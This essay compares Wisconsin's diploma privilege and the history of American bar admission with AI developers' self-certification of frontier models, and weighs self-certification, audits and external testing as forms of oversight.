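# Should AI developers certify their own models? Diploma privilege, the bar examination and external safety testing

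## What are diploma privilege and a developer's own safety certificate?

Diploma privilege allows law graduates to be admitted to legal practice on the basis of their degree, without a bar examination. Many American states offered it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Wisconsin is the only one that still does, and in the rest of the country nearly all new lawyers must first pass a written test that their law school neither sets nor marks. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are in a similar position to those earlier law schools. A developer tests its own model, judges the results against limits it wrote itself, and then releases the model to users in many countries.

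### Who licenses American lawyers

States license lawyers, mainly through their courts. In an overview for foreign regulators, Terry (2024) explains that a state's highest court typically governs admission, professional conduct and discipline, whereas in many other countries the legislature takes the lead. CLEAR, a committee on legal education and admissions that the state chief justices and court administrators set up in 2023, also describes state supreme courts as the profession's primary regulators. Lawyers need a licence from each state where they practise, or narrower permission, such as a court's leave to appear in a single case. Working without either is the unauthorised practice of law, which some states treat as a crime. A licence does not transfer automatically between states, so a lawyer who moves must apply again.

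Terry sorts the usual conditions for a law licence into "input" and "output" requirements, plus a check on character and fitness. The input requirement is education, normally a Juris Doctor (JD, the standard American law degree) from a school accredited by a council of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers. The output requirement is passing the bar examination.

That examination usually takes two days, and most states hold it every February and July. Around forty jurisdictions have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which is produced by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that writes test material for the states. The UBE has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two performance tasks, in which candidates draft a memo or brief from a file of documents. Candidates can transfer their scores between UBE jurisdictions. According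 to UDC Law's student guide, *Getting Started*, each jurisdiction still decides which examination to use, what score counts as a pass and which outside scores to accept. Most jurisdictions are moving to a successor, the NextGen UBE, between July 2026 and July 2028. The skills it covers include client counselling and negotiation, according to NCBE's *About the NextGen UBE*.

The examiners' stated aim is a modest one, which Cynthia Martin, a judge who once chaired NCBE's board, described in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, as "securing a sense of minimum competence" to protect the public. Even so, jurisdictions reported that only 63% of the 67,442 people who took the examination in 2025 passed, according to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics*.

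### A graduate in Wisconsin

A student who finishes her JD at the University of Wisconsin Law School does not have to take a bar examination to practise in the state. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Admission to the practice of law in Wisconsin*, her school certifies her legal competence, and the state's Board of Bar Examiners certifies her character and fitness. Graduates of the state's other law school, at Marquette University, have the same right.

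A friend who took the same degree in Illinois has no such option. He needs a UBE score of at least 260 and 21 hours of instruction in Wisconsin law and practice. If he is already a lawyer elsewhere, he can instead show three years of practice within the last five. Wisconsin's supreme court left diploma privilege unchanged when it adopted the UBE in March 2026. Third Branch eNews' *First Uniform Bar Examination expands pathway to practice in Wisconsin* reports that the court adopted the exam amid concern about a shortage of lawyers, and that 122 applicants registered for the first sitting that July.

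To qualify for the school's certificate, students must earn 60 of the degree's 90 credits in courses whose main purpose is the study of legal rules and principles as they arise in American courts and agencies. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Wisconsin Diploma Privilege Requirements* (2025) also lists nine mandatory subjects, including contracts, torts, evidence, and trusts and estates, and requires a C average in those subjects and across the 60 credits. A supreme court rule defines which kinds of course qualify, and an associate dean at the school applies the definition to the course list. According to the school's *Diploma Privilege*, the vast majority of its JD graduates meet the requirements.

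Wisconsin graduates who enter practice through diploma privilege have still been tested, because their own professors graded them in all nine of those subjects. They skip the bar examination, which someone else sets.

Diploma privilege is the main route to bar admission in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners' *2025 Annual Report* records 416 people admitted this way, or 57% of the total, compared with 110 by examination and 203 on proof of practice elsewhere. Nationally, the privilege accounts for a tiny share of admissions. The Bar Examiner's *Admissions to the Bar by Examination and by Transferred UBE Score, 2021–2025* (2026) records 41,713 admissions by examination in 2025, about 100 times the number admitted by diploma privilege in Wisconsin.

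A few other states have alternatives to the traditional examination that people sometimes group with diploma privilege, but New Hampshire and Oregon don't rely on the school's judgment alone. In 2025, New Hampshire admitted 24 people through an honours programme at its only law school, and Oregon admitted 44 through its Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination. The New Hampshire programme has a separate examination, and Oregon's bar examiners grade a portfolio of each applicant's supervised legal work.

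The Wisconsin graduate's licence also has limits. It lets her practise in Wisconsin and, according to her law school, in most federal agencies. To start her career in Chicago, she will normally have to sit the bar examination there.

### What it means to clear a model for release

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so several state laws use the amount of computation that went into training the model, and set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a vast quantity of text and other data until its outputs become useful. In Terry's terms, computation is an input measure. It gives a regulator a rough idea of which models deserve attention, but only testing can show what a given model can do.

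Clearing a model for release means deciding that people outside the company may use it. They may use it through an app or a connection to their own software, or download the weights if the developer publishes them. Before making this decision, the large developers generally test the model for a list of dangers, such as whether it would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Staff compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, its published rules for which risks it tests, what results count as dangerous and what it then does. The company usually publishes a system card with the model, which describes the tests and their results. Companies differ in who makes the final decision and how firmly the framework binds them.

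"Internal safety certification" is a convenient term for a developer's own finding, based on its own tests and thresholds, that a model is safe enough to release. No court or agency grants this certification as an official status, and the companies themselves talk of frameworks, system cards and deployment decisions.

The Wisconsin diploma differs from a developer's safety certificate because a state supreme court rule gives it legal force, and the same court sets much of the coursework behind it. An AI developer largely decides for itself what to test and what counts as passing. Recent state laws require developers to disclose more about how they reach the decision, but a system card is still a company's account of its own work.

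### Self-certification, audit and external test

A company that describes its model as "independently assessed" might mean that outsiders tested the model, or that they reviewed the company's procedures and found them in order. Much of the argument about AI oversight is confused because people use the same words for both claims.

Self-certification means that an institution vouches for its own product. A law school does this when it awards a diploma, and a developer does it when it decides to release a model. Both are well placed to judge, since the professors have watched the student for three years and the developer has complete access to its model and knows how it was made. But both also have a stake in the result, because the school wants its graduates to find work and the developer wants its product on the market.

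In an audit, an outsider examines the institution. The nearest legal counterpart is the accreditation of law schools. The ABA adopted standards for legal education in 1921, and the federal education department has recognised its council as the accreditor for the JD since 1952 (Salkin and Rosenblum, 2026, *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education*). The council's latest changes illustrate what such standards cover. In November 2026, it dropped the rule that full-time faculty must teach nearly all first-year classes, made it easier for schools to admit students without a bachelor's degree, and cut the number of credit hours that students must take in person (Hill, 2026, *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements*). These rules concern how a school runs and don't establish whether a particular graduate can draft a valid will.

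Accreditation can still have serious consequences for schools. Daniel Thies, then the council's outgoing chair, recalled in an interview in Conway's *What Is the Future of Law School Accreditation?* (2026) that some schools had been admitting too many students with little chance of passing the bar. Over about a decade, nine institutions closed or lost their accreditation after the council took action against them.

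A compliance audit of an AI developer would cover similar things, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised in its safety framework, whether the right people signed off on the results, and whether anyone changed a threshold shortly before release. An auditor could check all of these without using the model. An audit ends in a finding rather than the lasting status that accreditation gives a school, but both are judgements about an institution.

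In an external test, a body that the institution does not control examines the product itself. The bar examination is an example. Law schools do not write the questions, and in Wisconsin most of the lawyers on the Board of Bar Examiners take part in the grading. The equivalent for AI is testing by a government institute or an independent laboratory that gets access to the model and tries to find out what it will do. But a laboratory that depends on the developer for its access or its fee is less independent than a bar examiner, who answers to a court.

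The 2025 bar results give a rough indication of how much it matters which of these checks a regulator relies on, because they show how candidates from approved and unapproved institutions did on the same kind of test. Graduates of law schools without ABA approval made up 4% of candidates and had a pass rate of 33%, while graduates of foreign law schools made up 15% and had a pass rate of 35%. Given the overall rate of 63%, the remaining candidates, almost all of them from ABA-approved schools, must have passed at a rate of about 70%. Approval of the school therefore goes along with much better results, though this could be due as much to the students approved schools attract as to the teaching. But approval is far from a substitute for the exam result, since about three in ten candidates from approved schools failed and a third of those from unapproved schools passed.

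The same gap can exist in AI. A developer might follow its safety framework exactly, satisfy every auditor, and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the framework never required anyone to look for. A company with disorganized records might also have built a harmless model.

A state can change who approves its law schools and still require their graduates to pass the bar examination, as Texas recently did. In January 2026 the Texas supreme court took over the approval of law schools from the ABA, although its list for now contains every ABA-accredited school and no others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida, Ohio Consider Dropping ABA After Texas Cuts Ties* (2026). Florida's supreme court dropped its own ABA requirement the same month. By October, Tennessee had become the fifth state to reduce its reliance on the ABA, according to The College Fix's *Tennessee becomes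 5th state to end ABA’s law school accreditation monopoly* (2026).

Wisconsin has done roughly the reverse. Its two law schools hold ABA accreditation, its supreme court regulates the curriculum, and a state board investigates each applicant's character. Only an outside test of the graduate's knowledge is missing. Diploma privilege is therefore a form of self-certification by an inspected institution, which provides more assurance than a developer's word alone.

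With that qualification, the parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Legal practice | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Law school | Developer |
| Graduate | Model |
| Diploma | Internal safety certification |
| Accreditation of the school | Audit of the developer |
| Bar examination | External test of the model |
| Client | User |
| State line | National border |

Some of these pairs match less closely than others. For example, a bad lawyer mostly harms clients, while a model can harm people who have never used it. A Wisconsin lawyer who moves to another state must also apply for admission there, whereas a model can reach users abroad on the day of its release, often before any authority in their country has reviewed it.

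Wisconsin accepts certification from two law schools in place of a bar examination, on terms set by its supreme court. Under what conditions, if any, should a government accept a developer's own safety certificate in place of an external test of the model?

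## Why did American states give up diploma privilege?

American states have faced a version of this question with law schools. In the nineteenth century many of them admitted law school graduates to the bar without an examination, and during the twentieth all of those states except Wisconsin began requiring one.

### From oral examinations to diplomas

Most early American lawyers trained as apprentices, paying an established lawyer for instruction and experience. A judge or a practising lawyer then examined them orally. *The History of the U.S. Bar Exam, Part I*, Kiefer's account for the Law Library of Congress, describes these examinations as casual and not very difficult. In the late 1850s Abraham Lincoln examined an applicant named Jonathan Birch in a hotel room, and Birch later recalled that he hadn't realised it was an examination. Lincoln asked how many books Birch had read and what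 a contract was, told some stories about his own early practice, and gave him a letter of recommendation.

Lincoln was about as lenient as other examiners. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, says the typical examination consisted of six or seven minutes of questions from a local judge. Moran (2000), in *The Wisconsin Diploma Privilege*, adds that applicants who failed could look for a more sympathetic judge.

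Because the examination was so easy, few people saw a reason to pay for law school. Harvard's law school, which opened in 1817, enrolled an average of nine students a year in its first thirty years. The schools therefore asked state legislatures to excuse their graduates from the examination. In 1842 Virginia became the first to agree, excusing graduates of William and Mary and the University of Virginia. Louisiana, Mississippi, Georgia, New York, Tennessee and Michigan followed, as did Wisconsin in 1870. Kiefer dates the privilege from the 1870s, but it only became common then.

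Moran argues that the privilege raised standards in Wisconsin, because graduates had at least completed a course of study. George Neff Stevens, whose 1977 history Moran cites, saw no evidence that the schools were trying to raise standards. Both could be right. The schools wanted students, but the examination was so weak that a diploma was still better evidence of competence than passing it.

Written examinations changed that comparison. Massachusetts offered one in 1855, the county that includes Boston made it compulsory in 1876, and most states adopted them between 1890 and 1920. The examinations also made the privilege more valuable, since graduates who had it now avoided a serious test. According to Markovic, enrolment soared, particularly at the schools with the privilege. Kiefer reports 15 law schools in 1850, 102 in 1900 and 146 in 1920.

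### Which schools a state trusted

States differed over whose diplomas to accept, and Moran divides their rules into three forms. Under a universal privilege, a state admitted graduates of any American law school. A statewide privilege covered graduates of any law school in the state, and a state university privilege covered only graduates of the state's own law school.

A universal privilege meant trusting schools that the state did not run and could not easily inspect. Texas came close to this but kept a check on the schools. *Bar Admission*, a note in the St. Louis Law Review about a 1929 Arkansas law, describes a Texas statute that covered certain named schools, regardless of location, and any others that the state's bar examiners had investigated and found fully accredited. Texas was relying on inspection of the school instead of an examination of the graduate.

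States with a statewide privilege trusted private schools as well as public ones, provided they were close enough for local judges and lawyers to know their work. The narrowest form covered only a school that the state owned and paid for, which caused resentment among graduates of private schools and residents who had studied elsewhere. The St. Louis note describes a "long and harsh controversy" in Wisconsin between the state university, which had the privilege, and Marquette, which did not.

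At first, the most common form of diploma privilege covered only graduates of the state university. Moran writes that most states eventually granted a statewide privilege, but in 1929 seven of the twelve states on the St. Louis note's list still limited it to their own university. The usual arrangement was thus much narrower than letting every institution certify its own product, which is roughly what frontier AI developers do.

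### The decline, from 1917 to 1988

Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia had diploma privilege at some point, though Markovic puts the peak at sixteen jurisdictions at one time. Some states, including California in 1917, dropped it before the national profession took a position. Of the eight early adopters from Virginia to Wisconsin, only Mississippi, Georgia and Wisconsin were among the twelve states that still had it in 1929.

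In 1921 the American Bar Association resolved that a law degree alone should not be enough to admit anyone to practice, and that all applicants should face an examination "by public authority". The Association of American Law Schools, which represents the schools, opposed the privilege a few years later. Kiefer traces the decline of the privilege to the ABA's declaration. But the ABA is a private body that could not change any state's rules, and the states were slow to follow its position. Arkansas created its privilege eight years after the resolution, and Wisconsin extended its own in the 1930s.

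Counts of the states with diploma privilege in the late 1940s conflict. One count is nine states in 1948, while Markovic gives fifteen in 1949, a figure taken from Rozema's *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021). At least seven of the twelve states with the privilege in 1929 kept it past 1948, and Montana, which was not among the twelve, had it by 1970. Either total is possible, but both can be right only if the counts used different definitions.

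The counts are more reliable from 1970, when five states still had diploma privilege: Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wisconsin. All but Wisconsin gave it up in the 1980s. The dates usually given are 1981 for Mississippi, 1983 for Montana and South Dakota, and 1988 for West Virginia.

In 2014 Iowa's state bar association backed a proposal to revive diploma privilege by exempting graduates of the state's two law schools from the bar examination (Marquette Law School, *Iowa Supreme Court Contemplating Diploma Privilege*, 2014), but Iowa did not join Wisconsin in granting the privilege. Four states and the District of Columbia admitted some graduates without an examination in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Modern Diploma Privilege* (Christopher, 2023) reports that all five had returned to a bar examination by February 2021.

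### Bad schools and paying students

After 1921 the ABA's public case against the privilege rested largely on the uneven standards of law schools. Many schools had minimal entry requirements, and courses varied in length. In 1932 the dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school warned that "any Tom, Dick, or Harry" might start a school and send its graduates straight into practice. Bar leaders also suggested that the founders of such schools would advertise the privilege to attract students.

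These warnings were mostly about what might happen. Evening law schools were the main target of the complaints, but Markovic finds that only two ever gained the privilege, and only briefly. In 1938 the president of the Association of American Law Schools explained that accredited schools had to oppose the privilege because they feared it would not stay limited to "good law schools". Many leaders of the profession thought graduates of good schools did not need an examination.

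There is strong evidence that worry about the quality of law schools fed opposition to diploma privilege between the wars. That worry explains the last abolitions much less well. Only nine jurisdictions required a degree from an ABA-accredited school in 1935, but 46 did by 1979. Law schools had become far more alike by the time the last four states gave up the privilege, so the original complaint was much weaker.

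Even a good school has a financial reason to pass weak students. Christopher, who wants to revive the privilege in reformed form, accepts this objection to the old version. Students who fail courses are less likely to keep paying tuition, so a school in financial trouble may be tempted to give them low passing grades. The St. Louis note made the related objection in 1929 that the privilege removed the examination's check on a favoured school's work.

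Evidence that schools with the privilege lowered their standards is harder to find. Moran was "deeply disturbed" to find no bar examination for graduates on arriving to teach at Wisconsin, but became more willing to fail students because no later test would screen them out. Wisconsin graduates also did well when they sat examinations elsewhere. Ten of the twelve who took California's in July 1997 passed, as did 96% of those who took Illinois's for the first time in 1996–97. But graduates who left the state may have been stronger or better prepared than those who stayed.

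The conflict of interest is real, but there is only moderate support for the idea that it led states to give up diploma privilege. Law schools that joined the campaign against the privilege talked mainly about other schools' failings and much less about the temptations they faced themselves.

### Fewer competitors

Established lawyers had their own reasons to oppose diploma privilege. JURIST's *The Diploma Privilege Manifesto* (2020) describes an early campaign by New York City's bar association, founded in 1870. By 1875 the association was calling on the state to replace diploma privilege with a written examination under a permanent board, which the association would in practice control. The economy was in a depression, which gave practicing lawyers good reason to want fewer competitors.

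Markovic argues in detail that the later national campaign had similar motives, mixed with prejudice. Evening law schools had opened the profession to working-class, immigrant and minority students. The white Protestant leaders of the bar complained of "overcrowding" and feared for the profession's "American ideals". They wanted states to require college education and then a degree from an ABA-approved school, and abolishing the privilege was a crucial first step towards this. Markovic is a critic of the bar examination, but the evidence includes the leaders' own words.

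The record is clearest in South Carolina. In 1886 the state gave the privilege to graduates of the "state law school", and for two years officials read this to include Black graduates of Allen University. In 1888, Christopher writes, legislators rewrote the law to cover only the all-white University of South Carolina. The state opened a separate law school for Black students in 1947 rather than integrate the university. It abolished the privilege in 1950, just before the new school's first class graduated. A leading legislator said the new examination requirement was meant to "bar Negroes and some undesirable whites".

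Florida likewise dropped its privilege after setting up a law school for Black students in 1949. In Alabama, the state university's law school would not admit Black students, so the state paid for them to study elsewhere. When they came back, they had to take the bar examination, because the privilege covered only the university's own graduates. Alabama abolished the privilege in 1961, when a second accredited law school moved to the state.

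Exclusion is therefore the explanation with the best direct evidence, at least for South Carolina. For Florida and Alabama, Markovic's argument depends more on timing. None of this explains why California gave up diploma privilege in 1917 or why the four states did so in the 1980s. In Alabama, white graduates of the state university for years skipped an examination that Black graduates had to pass, which also complicates the idea that the diploma was a more open route into the profession than the examination.

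### Keeping control of admission

Apart from concerns about quality, there was an argument about who should control admission to the bar. The ABA's resolution called for an examination by "public authority", and one of the standard objections Moran lists is that law schools could use diploma privilege to get around the state's control of the bar. On this view, even an excellent school should not decide who receives a public licence.

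The argument was common, but a court can also keep control without an examination by telling law schools what to teach, as Wisconsin's supreme court did in 1971. Judges also did not always oppose the privilege. In 1974 a federal court in Montana rejected a challenge by a University of Chicago graduate who objected to taking an examination that the state's own law graduates could skip. Montana still abolished its privilege years later. The wish for control helps explain why states would not leave admission entirely to law schools, but there is weaker evidence that it led them to choose an examination.

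### Did lawyers' mobility end the privilege?

There is little historical evidence that diploma privilege ended because lawyers began moving to states where nobody knew their law school, although that explanation would be a convenient precedent for testing AI models.

*The Bar Exam*, an article in the Thomas M. Cooley Law Review, argues that a standardised examination became necessary because lawyers were practising outside the states where they had passed the bar. That might explain why states came to share an examination, but not why they abolished diploma privilege, since a state could do that and still set its own examination, as many did for decades. The timing also counts against mobility as the explanation, because only about five states still had the privilege when the first multistate test was introduced in 1972.

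Mobility was not among the reasons in the ABA's 1921 resolution or the objections in the St. Louis note, and Markovic's history of the decline does not list it as a cause. The closest argument came from residents who had studied in another state and complained that they had to take an examination while graduates of the local school did not. A state could have met this complaint about unequal treatment by extending the privilege to more schools.

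In Wisconsin, the privilege seems to have discouraged graduates from leaving. A dean at the state university told Marquette Wire, a student news outlet, that the state had enacted it to encourage them to stay. Goldman, a former Marquette professor, writes in *Wisconsin Diploma Privilege Ruling Comments* that Marquette students could start work in Wisconsin immediately, whereas moving to another state usually meant months of unpaid study for its bar examination.

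Mobility might have played some part in the 1980s, when the last four states to give up diploma privilege had a multistate test available. These were small, mostly rural states, each with a single accredited law school, which the state ran. But Marquette Law School's account gives only "a variety of reasons" for their decisions, and these remain the least explained abolitions. The fall of diploma privilege therefore isn't good support for the argument that AI models need outside tests because they cross borders.

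### Why Wisconsin kept it

The abstract of *The Wisconsin Diploma Privilege* points to the state's small bar and the close ties between its lawyers, judges, legislators and law schools. But Moran adds that several other states share these features, and the four that abolished the privilege in the 1980s were also small. Wisconsin also differed in that both of its law schools came to have the privilege and its supreme court took charge of much of what their students had to study.

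Marquette's faculty did not originally want diploma privilege. In 1926 Carl Zollman, a professor there, called it a "gift of the Greeks" and predicted that it would damage morale. The legislature extended it anyway. Some accounts date this to 1931 and others to 1933, apparently because there were two laws. The 1931 law covered any school in the state whose standards the supreme court found to be as high as the state university's. The legislature passed the second law in 1933, after a dispute with the court over who had the power to admit lawyers. That law covered resident graduates of any law school in Wisconsin that the ABA's council had approved, according to the terms the court quoted in *In re Admission of Certain Persons to the Bar of the State*. The privilege was now statewide and depended on accreditation, and two law schools stood to lose if it ended.

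The more important change began in December 1968, when a committee at the University of Wisconsin's law school proposed making every course after the first year optional. Rofes (1999), in *Mandatory Obsolescence*, reconstructs the episode from the school's and the court's papers. The committee argued that the law had grown too large for any fixed set of subjects to be essential to every lawyer. The faculty agreed early in 1969 and cut compulsory credits from about 60 to 32. Students could now graduate without studying evidence or constitutional law, and diploma privilege let them enter practice without a state examination.

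The supreme court responded by drafting its own requirements, with help from the state bar. Its March 1970 proposal would have required anyone using the privilege to take nine specific subjects and to earn at least 80% of their credits from a list of 28 subjects.

The university objected that the court had not identified any problem to solve. It argued that lawyers in some kinds of practice would never use a given subject on the list, that this was true of almost every subject, and that a well-trained lawyer could learn whatever a case required. The proposal threatened Marquette much less, because its curriculum was still mostly compulsory and one of its professors had just become president-elect or president of the state bar. Marquette supported the idea and suggested more precise terms.

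Marquette's draft set minimum credits for each compulsory subject, from four for contracts to one for legal ethics, for a total of 30. It proposed replacing the court's list of 28 subjects with a 60-credit requirement, worded much like the definition the University of Wisconsin applies to its courses today. The rules that took effect in 1971 included both numbers. By the late 1990s the 30 credits had to cover ten subjects, including real property, criminal law and procedure, and wills and estates. Students needed an average of 77 in those courses and also across the full 60 credits.

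Rofes considers the compulsory list arbitrary and argues the court froze an old idea of what a new lawyer should know. But Rofes also thinks the court meant to protect the privilege from its critics. Other states were abolishing theirs, some people in Wisconsin wanted to do the same, and there was talk of a third law school in Milwaukee. The new rules gave defenders an answer to the complaint that schools could hand out licences on whatever terms they liked. Moran quotes a description of the result as "the most restrictive diploma privilege statute ever written".

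This is probably the best explanation for why the privilege lasted in Wisconsin, though we can't know what would have happened without the 1971 rules. In 1989, the year after West Virginia gave up its privilege, Wisconsin admitted 439 of its 920 new lawyers by diploma, according to Gargoyle, the state university law school's magazine. Twenty years later the privilege faced a federal class action, which Marquette Law School's *Diploma-Privilege Case Continues* (2009) covered. The plaintiffs argued that Wisconsin discriminated against interstate commerce by excusing only graduates of its own schools from the bar exam. A trial judge dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it in 2009, but the privilege survived.

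## What happened when a lawyer crossed a state line?

Wisconsin's supreme court has some reason to trust a diploma from either of the state's law schools, since it sets much of what their students must study and can tighten the rules if standards slip. Illinois courts have no such power over those schools. If a new Wisconsin graduate could move to Chicago and open an office, any clients harmed by her mistakes would be in Illinois, but the school that vouched for her would be subject to the Wisconsin court's rules.

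A receiving state has much the same problem with lawyers who passed a bar examination in their home state, because it did not write that examination or choose the pass mark. States have retested newcomers, admitted them only after some years of practice, or agreed with other states to use the same test.

### A second examination

The most cautious response is to disregard the lawyer's existing licence and make her take the local examination. The receiving state then relies mostly on its own examiners. It usually still depends on the ABA's approval of her law school, but not on the school's grades. The examination can also cover local law, which matters most in Louisiana, whose legal system comes from European civil law rather than English common law.

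The federal appeals judge Posner (2009) listed the burdens this caution places on the lawyer in *Corrine Wiesmueller, et al v. John Kosobucki, et al*, a case about Wisconsin's rules. They include long preparation (often with a paid review course), a delay before she can work, and the risk of failing and having to start again. An experienced specialist also has to relearn subjects she never uses. A tax lawyer might spend weeks revising criminal procedure, and her marks in it would be poor evidence of her skill in tax law.

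The State Bar of Wisconsin's undated *PILS Blog Kate Cook Admissions Survey* lists seven states that still give experienced lawyers no general way around the examination: California, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Louisiana, Nevada and South Carolina. Several of them make narrow exceptions, such as South Carolina's for deans and tenured professors at two of its law schools (NCBE, *Chart 14*). Louisiana can cite its unusual law as a reason for being strict. The other six have common-law systems like their neighbours', so protecting clients is a weaker explanation for their strictness, and local lawyers clearly gain from having fewer competitors.

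### Years of practice in place of a test

In most other states an experienced lawyer can apply for admission on motion, a term NCBE uses for admission without further testing, although some states require a separate ethics examination, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE). The applicant files certificates of good standing from the places where she is already licensed, goes through a character check and pays a fee. According to the Wisconsin survey, 42 states and the District of Columbia offer this route, with fees ranging from $400 in New York to $2,500 in Montana, New Mexico and Virginia. In 2012, when an ABA commission urged the remaining states to adopt it, 39 states and the District offered it.

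Most of these states require three years of practice in the past five, or five in the past seven. They also differ in how many hours count as practice. Minnesota requires at least 1,000 hours a year over three years, while Wyoming requires 300 hours a year over five. A lawyer could therefore qualify in Wyoming with half the total hours needed in Minnesota.

A state that admits a lawyer on motion relies on her home state to have admitted her on sensible grounds, investigated any complaints about her and disciplined her if they were true. Her record gives the receiving state some evidence of how she has behaved with real clients, which no examination can provide. That evidence is weak, because a clean record means only that nobody has proved serious misconduct, and many clients can't tell bad legal work from bad luck.

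Some states also consider past bar examination results. Virginia rejects applicants who have failed a bar examination more than twice, wherever they took it, and Iowa does the same after five failures. Wisconsin rejects anyone who has failed its own examination, so a lawyer who failed it is worse off than an equally experienced one who never took it.

Other conditions have nothing to do with competence. Of the 42 states, 22 require reciprocity for admission on motion, meaning that they admit another state's lawyers only if that state would admit theirs. Georgia goes further and applies the rules of a newcomer's home state if they are stricter than its own, according to NCBE's *Chart 15*. Wisconsin used to have a reciprocity rule, quoted in *Matter of Bar Admission of Wadsworth*, that excluded lawyers who relied on practice in a state that did not admit Wisconsin lawyers on the same basis.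 By January 2009 Wisconsin had dropped the condition, and Wisconsin Law Journal's *The State Bar did what?* (2009) called its rules on experienced out-of-state lawyers "the most permissive" in the country.

Reciprocity makes more sense as a bargaining tool than as a test of competence. It gives other states a reason to admit outside lawyers, but a lawyer isn't less competent because her home state keeps them out.

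### The multistate test of 1972

Admission on motion doesn't help a new graduate, who hasn't practised yet. A common test could help, and the first large step towards one was the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), introduced in 1972. It is now the multiple-choice part of the UBE. Candidates in different states answer the same questions, 25 of which are currently unscored and being tested for future use. NCBE marks the answers and converts the results to a scale from 40 to 200. Nearly every state came to use the MBE, typically alongside essay questions.

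A state that adopted the MBE had to trust NCBE to write sound questions and mark them correctly, but it could keep its own essays and pass mark, so it did not have to trust any other state.

That design suggests that helping lawyers move between states was at most a secondary aim. Passing in one state did not entitle anyone to practise in another, and a multiple-choice test that is quick to mark is useful even to a state that never admits outsiders. The Thomas M. Cooley Law Review article that traces standardised testing to lawyers' mobility therefore explains the UBE better than it explains the 1972 test.

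Once candidates in many states had scores on the same scale, a receiving state could use those scores to decide whom to admit. The District of Columbia at one time admitted some outside lawyers on this basis, according to an older entry in NCBE's chart. They needed a degree from an ABA-approved school, admission by examination in their home jurisdiction, an MBE score of 133 and an MPRE score of 75. The District relied much more on the common part of the examination than on anything particular to the home state.

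### Scores that travel

The examiners made mobility an explicit aim of the UBE. NCBE says that participating jurisdictions administer and grade the exam uniformly and that it "results in a portable score". Missouri and North Dakota were the first to use it, in February 2011. The ABA endorsed it in 2016, the year New York began using it. By the time Wisconsin adopted it in 2026, 41 of 56 American jurisdictions had already done so.

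The UBE requires more trust between states than the MBE did. NCBE marks the multiple-choice section, but the state where the candidate sits the exam marks the essays and performance tasks. Illinois may therefore rely on graders in Minnesota whom it did not appoint. It also accepts an exam that consists entirely of NCBE's questions and doesn't test local law. States can add their own test or course on local law, as New York does with its New York Law Exam.

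Some lawyers think the states have given up too much. In 2020 a task force commissioned by the New York State Bar concluded that the examination's "fundamental purpose", protecting the public, had been lost since the state adopted the UBE. Virginia's bar examiners decided in 2016 that joining would not be in the interest of the state's public or its courts. California and Florida, two of the largest legal markets, have also stayed out. Critics object to the UBE's lack of state law and to NCBE's control over admission.

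The objection about local law is reasonable for a new lawyer who will handle, say, house sales from the first week, but it is weaker in states that already admit experienced outsiders without testing them on local law. In New York, for example, a lawyer with five years' recent practice in another state can join the bar on motion. If ignorance of New York law seriously endangered clients, that route would be risky too, unless years of practice elsewhere make up for the ignorance.

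Ten jurisdictions held the first sitting of the UBE's successor, the NextGen UBE, in July 2026, and another 13 plan to start in July 2027. The new version takes a day and a half, in three sessions of three hours. Until the change is complete, candidates will arrive with scores from either examination, and a receiving state will have to decide how the scores compare.

### One score, two pass marks

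Suppose a graduate takes the UBE in Minnesota and scores 263 out of 400. Minnesota's pass mark is 260, so she qualifies there. Wisconsin also requires 260, so she can use the same score to practise there if she meets the state's other conditions. Illinois requires 266 and will reject her score.

She gave the same answers to the same graders in each case. If she had taken the examination in Chicago and received the same score, she would have failed at home, even though that score was high enough for Wisconsin.

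The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) doesn't test any state's own law, so differences in state law can't explain the gap in pass marks. Each state's pass mark depends on how weak a candidate it is willing to license, and perhaps on how badly it needs lawyers.

Pass marks among UBE jurisdictions run from 260 to 270. North Dakota accepts scores for two years, Illinois for four and Iowa for five. The states have agreed on how to measure candidates, but each still sets its own pass mark and decides how long a score remains valid. That is probably one reason so many were willing to join.

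### Moving with a Wisconsin diploma

A Wisconsin graduate admitted through diploma privilege has no bar examination score to transfer. After a few years of practice, though, she may be able to join another state's bar without an examination, depending on the state.

In the State Bar of Wisconsin's survey, 28 other states and the District of Columbia allow lawyers first admitted through diploma privilege to apply for admission on motion. Thirteen states offer admission on motion but exclude these lawyers. Rhode Island allows them to apply but makes all experienced applicants take the essay and performance parts of its examination. The remaining seven states have no general route to admission on motion.

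All four of Wisconsin's neighbours are among the 28. To practise in Chicago, the graduate could work in Wisconsin for three years and then apply to Illinois. She would also need to pass the MPRE, an ethics test that Wisconsin does not require. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bar Admission in Other States* notes that most students who plan to be licensed elsewhere take it while at law school. Her years of practice would not be enough to get her admitted in Portland, because Oregon limits admission on motion to lawyers who have passed another jurisdiction's bar examination.

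Oregon's position is odd because it licenses some of its own new lawyers based on a portfolio of supervised work. A state's history with diploma privilege doesn't reliably predict its position either. Of the four states that ended diploma privilege in the 1980s, Mississippi, South Dakota and West Virginia admit lawyers on motion who were licensed through another state's privilege, and Montana doesn't.

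The figure of 28 slightly overstates how easy it is to move. Tennessee requires a petition and a hearing, and Wyoming requires a waiver request, according to NCBE. Arkansas accepts diploma privilege in principle but does not list Wisconsin among its reciprocal states, an omission that may be a mistake, according to the survey. By contrast, Colorado normally requires an earlier bar examination but lets applicants ask its supreme court for a waiver. Ohio once accepted these lawyers only if they had passed a bar examination elsewhere, but it has since dropped that condition.

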